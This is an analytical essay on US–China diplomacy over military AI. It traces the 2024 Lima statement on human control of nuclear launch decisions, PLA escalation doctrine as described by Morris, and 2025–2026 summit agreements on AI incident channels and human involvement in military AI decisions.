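Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, a year and a day after their Woodside summit. In the American summary of the meeting, both presidents affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made this statement before, according to APR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

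The presidents did not sign a document. Each government published its own account, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two together. The nuclear sentence is almost the same in both, but the Chinese account uses "stressed" where the American one uses "affirmed". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) then adds a sentence on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which the Chinese account omits. This fits Zhao's remark about the word "responsible", though Beijing has not explained the omission. It also supports Wang's guess that agreement would be harder beyond nuclear weapons.

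Sullivan made modest claims for the statement when he spoke to reporters after the meeting, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He called the statement a basic principle to build on and said further steps depended on China. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the statement forward.

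### How easy was it?

Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a text on military AI at an international conference in Seoul. A reporter reminded Sullivan of this, described the text as ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked how China's position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese and said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and that there was one now.

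China's refusal to sign the Seoul document is weaker evidence against Morris than it looks. The document covered military AI in general, so China may have objected to something other than human control over nuclear weapons. Signing a document that many governments drafted is also different from agreeing on one sentence with Washington. Still, the refusal shows that Beijing did not consider such control important enough to accept the rest of the document.

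Sullivan's January 2026 article is the most direct challenge. He concedes that the Lima sentence "may sound like diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person wants AI in control of nuclear weapons, but he writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". He does not mention Morris and was probably answering a common view.

According to Sullivan, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the effort had probably begun by the time Morris spoke. Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay: Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and an agreement with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow, because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also mentions reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks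 of any kind for months.

Sullivan has an interest in making the negotiation sound difficult, because he was partly responsible for the result. But the dates support his account, since the press expected an agreement in November 2023 and the governments did not announce one until November 2024.

Neither of his reasons suggests that China wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so Morris was right that both sides could accept the principle. He gave no timetable, but if he also meant that they would accept it quickly, he was wrong. His 2022 article explains the delay better than his comment to New Scientist does. It described a Chinese leadership that suspects American motives for seeking talks and looks for an advantage in them. Such a leadership would not immediately make even a promise that required little of it.

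Nuclear risk seems to have been relatively easy compared with other AI subjects. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey in which experts rated twelve possible topics for an official US–China dialogue on AI safety. Among the specialists on US–China relations, only nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software scored above 50 per cent for feasibility, both narrowly. These specialists knew about the Lima meeting when they answered, which may have raised the nuclear score.

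### What the Lima sentence leaves open

Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, satellites and radars collect data, software and analysts judge whether an attack is under way, and staff officers prepare options. The leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, so either country could use AI at every earlier stage and still comply with it.

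Early warning is the most worrying case. A leader who has a few minutes to respond can't independently check a computer's finding that missiles are on the way. The leader would still make the decision, but would base it on a judgement that no person had tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that full automation is unlikely because there is no data from real nuclear wars on which to train such systems, and because it has proved very hard to make AI withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. These are also reasons to distrust AI that only gives the warning.

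AI used for intelligence could cause trouble even if it made no errors. If American software became good at finding China's road-mobile missiles in satellite images, Chinese leaders might fear losing the missiles and feel pressure to use them early in a war, even though the software made no decisions about nuclear use. AI that drafts options for a leader can cause a different problem by leaving out a choice that a human adviser would have offered.

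Banning AI from all of this work would be hard to justify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists useful applications such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and helping with operational planning. It recommends meaningful human control in nuclear "decision-making processes", a wider standard than control over the final decision.

Washington had already used wider language in a promise that it removed from its declaration in 2023. That promise covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, and "informing" would include early warning, intelligence and advice. The Lima sentence has no such word, and Sullivan has not said whether the Americans asked for it.

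The two governments did not define "human control" either. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, partly because there are no agreed definitions or ways of holding anyone to account. China's position on autonomous weapons shows how much a definition can matter. As Breaking Defense explains, Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. This lets China support a ban that would exempt the vast majority of the systems a military might want. If Beijing read the Lima sentence the same way, a nuclear system with an off switch might count as under human control.

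Neither side can check what the other is doing. Sullivan contrasts AI with missiles and warheads, which have signatures that inspectors can detect and count. Algorithms are much harder to count, and it is harder still to find out everything an algorithm can do. A rule that a person must approve a launch exists in procedures and software, which a military keeps secret and could change after an inspection. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. Chinese officials can read what Congress has asked for, but they cannot see whether the military complies.

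## 2025 and 2026: Chinese escalation doctrine, missing sources and new channels

After his comment to New Scientist, Morris returned to an older subject of his, what Chinese officers want from a crisis. He wrote a paper on it and presented the argument on 26 March 2025 to Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon programme that brings in outside experts for American commands. SMA's summary, *China’s Views on Escalation and Crisis Management* (2025), outlines his argument.

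### Effective control

Morris told SMA that Chinese leaders consider tension with the West, and above all with the United States, inevitable. China's power is growing and the two countries want different things. The PLA therefore treats a crisis as something to prepare for, and it has a doctrine for the purpose called "effective control" (*youxiao kongzhi*), which tells political and military leaders how to act as a crisis unfolds. It has four elements:

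- **Shaping the situation.** China tries to steer events through what it tells its adversary and its own public.
- **Controlling the escalation of the crisis.** China pursues its strategic aims while staying out of conventional war.
- **Curbing the war.** China makes graduated attacks, for example on computer networks or infrastructure, to press the adversary into submission.
- **Winning the war.** In open fighting, China uses every resource it has to secure victory.

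Some of these names could mislead an American reader. In Morris's account, China is still trying to gain something while "controlling escalation," though the phrase sounds like calming things down. The term "curbing the war" is more dangerous because it includes acts that many governments would consider the start of a war. A PLA planner might order a cyberattack on a port to keep a conflict small, but the country that owned the port would probably not see the attack as restraint.

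According to SMA, Morris said that China's deterrence strategy also includes compellence, which Western strategists usually keep separate from deterrence. Classical deterrence aims to stop an adversary from doing something, such as sending a warship, while compellence aims to change what it is already doing, such as by pressing it to withdraw a warship that has arrived. The difference affects how Washington should interpret a threat. American forces can satisfy a purely deterrent threat by staying where they are, but if the threat is meant to compel, staying put counts as defiance and may bring more pressure.

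Morris added that China uses deterrence mainly to keep the risk of war low until conditions for fighting improve. If so, China's restraint in one crisis is weak evidence that it will show restraint in the next.

*Planning for Escalation*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Asian Research, supports part of this. It covers two decades of Chinese civilian and military writing and finds a shared confidence that a country with the right tools can control escalation. It also describes PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk. They may accept a danger they think they can measure and avoid a smaller one they can't.

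Morris also discussed the paper on the German Marshall Fund podcast *China's View on Escalation and Crisis Management*. The topics included the PLA's doctrine of seizing the initiative, its reluctance to use force, misperception on both sides, and the value of tabletop exercises. Seizing the initiative is hard to reconcile with controlling escalation, because a side that moves first gives its opponent less time to interpret the move. Neither the podcast's list of topics nor SMA's summary of the talk mentions AI.

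### Morris's advice to Washington

In the talk, Morris urged American decision-makers to learn the doctrine and its vocabulary, and to stop China from controlling the story of a crisis and assigning the blame. He said they should show that China's "gray zone" actions, meaning pressure short of open force, have significant consequences for China. They should also make clear to Beijing that a threat to American or allied interests in the region would meet a firm response.

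Much of this continues his 2022 proposal to treat crisis management as a form of deterrence, with more attention to public opinion and allies. It also follows from the doctrine as he describes it, because if Beijing expects a limited attack to make an adversary give in, a credible promise to retaliate removes the reason for the attack.

The advice about getting ahead of Beijing's public account of a crisis is harder to follow, because American officials would have to speak early, possibly before they knew what had happened. The US Pacific Command did this after the 2001 collision, and it caused some problems. Morris had wanted agencies to prepare their public statements in advance, which would help with the wording but would not supply missing facts.

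### An illustration: a collision with an unmanned vessel

The following example does not come from Morris. Suppose that an American destroyer collides at night with a Chinese unmanned vessel in the South China Sea. The collision damages the destroyer's hull, injures two sailors and sinks the Chinese vessel.

China begins by shaping the situation. Within hours, state media report that the destroyer entered Chinese waters and rammed a research craft, and the foreign ministry gives Washington the same account. The PLA may not yet know whether the collision happened because an operator on shore made a mistake, the navigation software failed, or a commander ordered a close pass. By blaming the destroyer at once, Beijing commits itself to a version of events that its own engineers might later disprove.

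Next, China tries to control the escalation while gaining something from it. Coast guard ships surround the wreck to keep American salvage crews away (deterrence), and Beijing demands an apology and an end to patrols in the area (compellence). No shots have been fired, but when American officials call, their Chinese counterparts don't pick up.

Washington then sends a second destroyer to protect the first. Beijing decides that Washington needs a shock and moves to curbing the war by launching a cyberattack that shuts down a port on Guam for a day. Chinese planners expect the Americans to back off. But with two sailors injured, no explanation and now an attack on US territory, the Americans may conclude that a war has begun. If they retaliate with force, both sides could soon be fighting to win.

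Because there was no crew in this scenario, no Chinese sailor has died. Beijing therefore faces less public anger than it did in 2001, when it lost a pilot, which should make a settlement easier. But the 2014 rules for encounters depend on crews talking to each other by radio, and an unmanned vessel may not answer. Neither government can then be sure whether anyone intended the collision. If *Planning for Escalation* is right about PLA planners, they would find this doubt especially hard to tolerate. It is difficult to say whether it would make them more cautious or push them to act early to regain control.

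### Why outsiders know so little about Chinese plans for AI

Predicting any of this with confidence requires knowing how the PLA plans to use unmanned and AI-controlled systems. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, published by War on the Rocks on 2 July, Morris (2026) argues that this knowledge is becoming harder to get.

Morris starts with the question of how China would react if the United States moved forces or struck a certain target. He often hears it at conferences and in wargames, including dozens he took part in at RAND and elsewhere. Players need a thorough knowledge of PLA doctrine to answer it well, but the authoritative texts available to outsiders are "drying up". Institutions tied to the Chinese military publish fewer of them, and organisational reforms in the PLA have made many older ones obsolete.

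AI, autonomous systems and hypersonic weapons make the problem worse. Morris writes that the Chinese armed forces are studying and training for these technologies and will inevitably field new weapons and tactics. But outsiders know very little about how they fit into Chinese strategy and campaign plans. A campaign plan connects a country's broad aims to what particular forces do, for instance in a blockade. Without knowing the plan, an analyst may know that the PLA has a drone but not when a commander would launch it or who could recall it.

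Newspapers and journals do not replace the missing sources. Morris finds that outlets such as *People's Liberation Army Daily* are either vague about the use of new technology in war or full of political jargon. Analysts have to piece together partial sources, and competent analysts can reach different conclusions. Less capable analysts tend to assume that the PLA would act as Americans would.

Chinese rules have also become stricter. On 8 February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released measures on sharing military information online. The regulator said it was responding to false information and leaked secrets. The measures ban people from producing, copying or spreading military secrets, defence industry secrets and other undisclosed information, and apply to individual social media users as well as companies. Morris, citing CNN, lists forbidden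 subjects including weapons tests, exercises, deployments, and the structure and capabilities of units that the PLA has not made public.

The shortage affects Morris's own work too. The summary of his 2025 talk names one PLA text, from 2013, and the textbook he relied on in 2022 dates from 2020. Effective control may well still guide Chinese leaders, since he describes it as deeply embedded in party and military thinking. But the older text cannot show how the PLA would apply the doctrine with the AI systems it has now, which are far more capable than any that existed in 2013.

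### A public translation service

Morris wants the US government to revive the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign news and documents for the government and was once available to scholars. Its successor, the Open Source Enterprise, no longer serves the public. The revived service would be taxpayer-funded and run on an existing platform, such as the Library of Congress. It would translate foreign military and political news, articles and textbooks, especially those about the PLA.

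A translation service would help most with material that is public in China but unknown abroad because few foreign analysts have the time or language skills to read it. More people could then check interpretations of it, including Morris's. But the service couldn't provide texts that the PLA doesn't release, and Morris blames the PLA for much of the shortage. The added publicity might even give Chinese censors a reason to withdraw more texts.

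Morris concedes that new texts might not ease the "acute security dilemma" between the two countries, in which each side alarms the other by arming for its own safety. A Chinese plan for using AI in a war over Taiwan, for example, could confirm American fears. But he claims the texts would at least help outsiders better understand Chinese war aims and signals, which matters when an officer has to decide whether a cyberattack is a warning or the start of a larger attack.

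The two governments can also share some of this through the briefings on new strategy papers under the 2014 notification memorandum. The Pentagon could learn about Chinese thinking on AI from these briefings, but they would not help scholars, because the memorandum restricts what either side may pass on.

Scholars and former officials have discussed military AI more directly in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, described it in a joint article in 2020. The participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how much human oversight such weapons need. Both governments would have to accept limits of this kind, whereas Washington could set up Morris's translation service alone. The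 two efforts could support each other, because it is hard to negotiate limits on AI weapons without knowing how the other side plans to use them.

### New military channels

Official contacts picked up again while Morris was writing about doctrine. In early November 2025, just after meeting Dong Jun in Kuala Lumpur, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced that the two had agreed to set up military channels to keep their forces apart and calm any problems that arose.

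Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) is less enthusiastic, interpreting Xi's talk of "strategic stability" as an attempt to extend the trade truce and gain time. This resembles Morris's view of Chinese deterrence as a way of waiting for better conditions, although CSIS considers tariffs and export controls as well as Taiwan.

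Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced more concrete results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

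The two governments again published slightly different accounts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November". The Chinese government did not use the American term, although the White House said, according to CBS News, that the two leaders had agreed on it. The difference is trivial in itself, but it could matter that neither text explains what counts as an "incident" or which officials would answer a call.

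In the illustration above, it is unclear which channel American officials should use, because the sinking of an unmanned vessel could count as an AI incident, a military crisis or an ordinary accident at sea. If Chinese officials needed approval before choosing a channel, having an extra one could add to the delay that Morris and Marcrum described in 2022. The extra channel could work better if both countries were victims, for example of an AI system that neither controlled. Beijing would then have good reason to want information, as it did in the autumn of 2020, and nobody in Washington to blame.

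The military memorandum is closer, at least in name, to what Morris asked for in 2022, because it covers prevention. On 15 November the South China Morning Post reported that the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before the next summit, but that disputes within the US administration were holding up the talks. Церковный (2026) relayed the report in the Russian magazine Profile, in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. Morris and Marcrum had attributed failures of communication mainly to Beijing, but they had also advised Washington to put its own decision-making in order, and the delay supports that advice.

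### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a more specific account the next day in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him at length. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, so he had an interest in making it sound substantial.

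Bessent described its scope in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then spoke only of "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would cover a drone setting its own course, and the others leave each military to decide what is major.

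Even the narrower version covers more than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", whereas the word in the Lima statement was "control". An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved but may control very little. In the collision example, nobody launched a major operation, so the understanding would not apply until the crisis was far advanced.

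Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. In 2023, Morris had expected the two countries to agree to keep a human in the loop for nuclear escalation. Three years later, according to Bessent, their presidents extended the principle to conventional forces, where other experts had expected agreement to be harder. The presidents may have reached agreement by leaving the terms vague.

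On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump as planned. Beijing had cancelled military talks in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but it has always treated Taiwan as more serious than technology. AsiaOne reports that the presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce are the main unfinished business.
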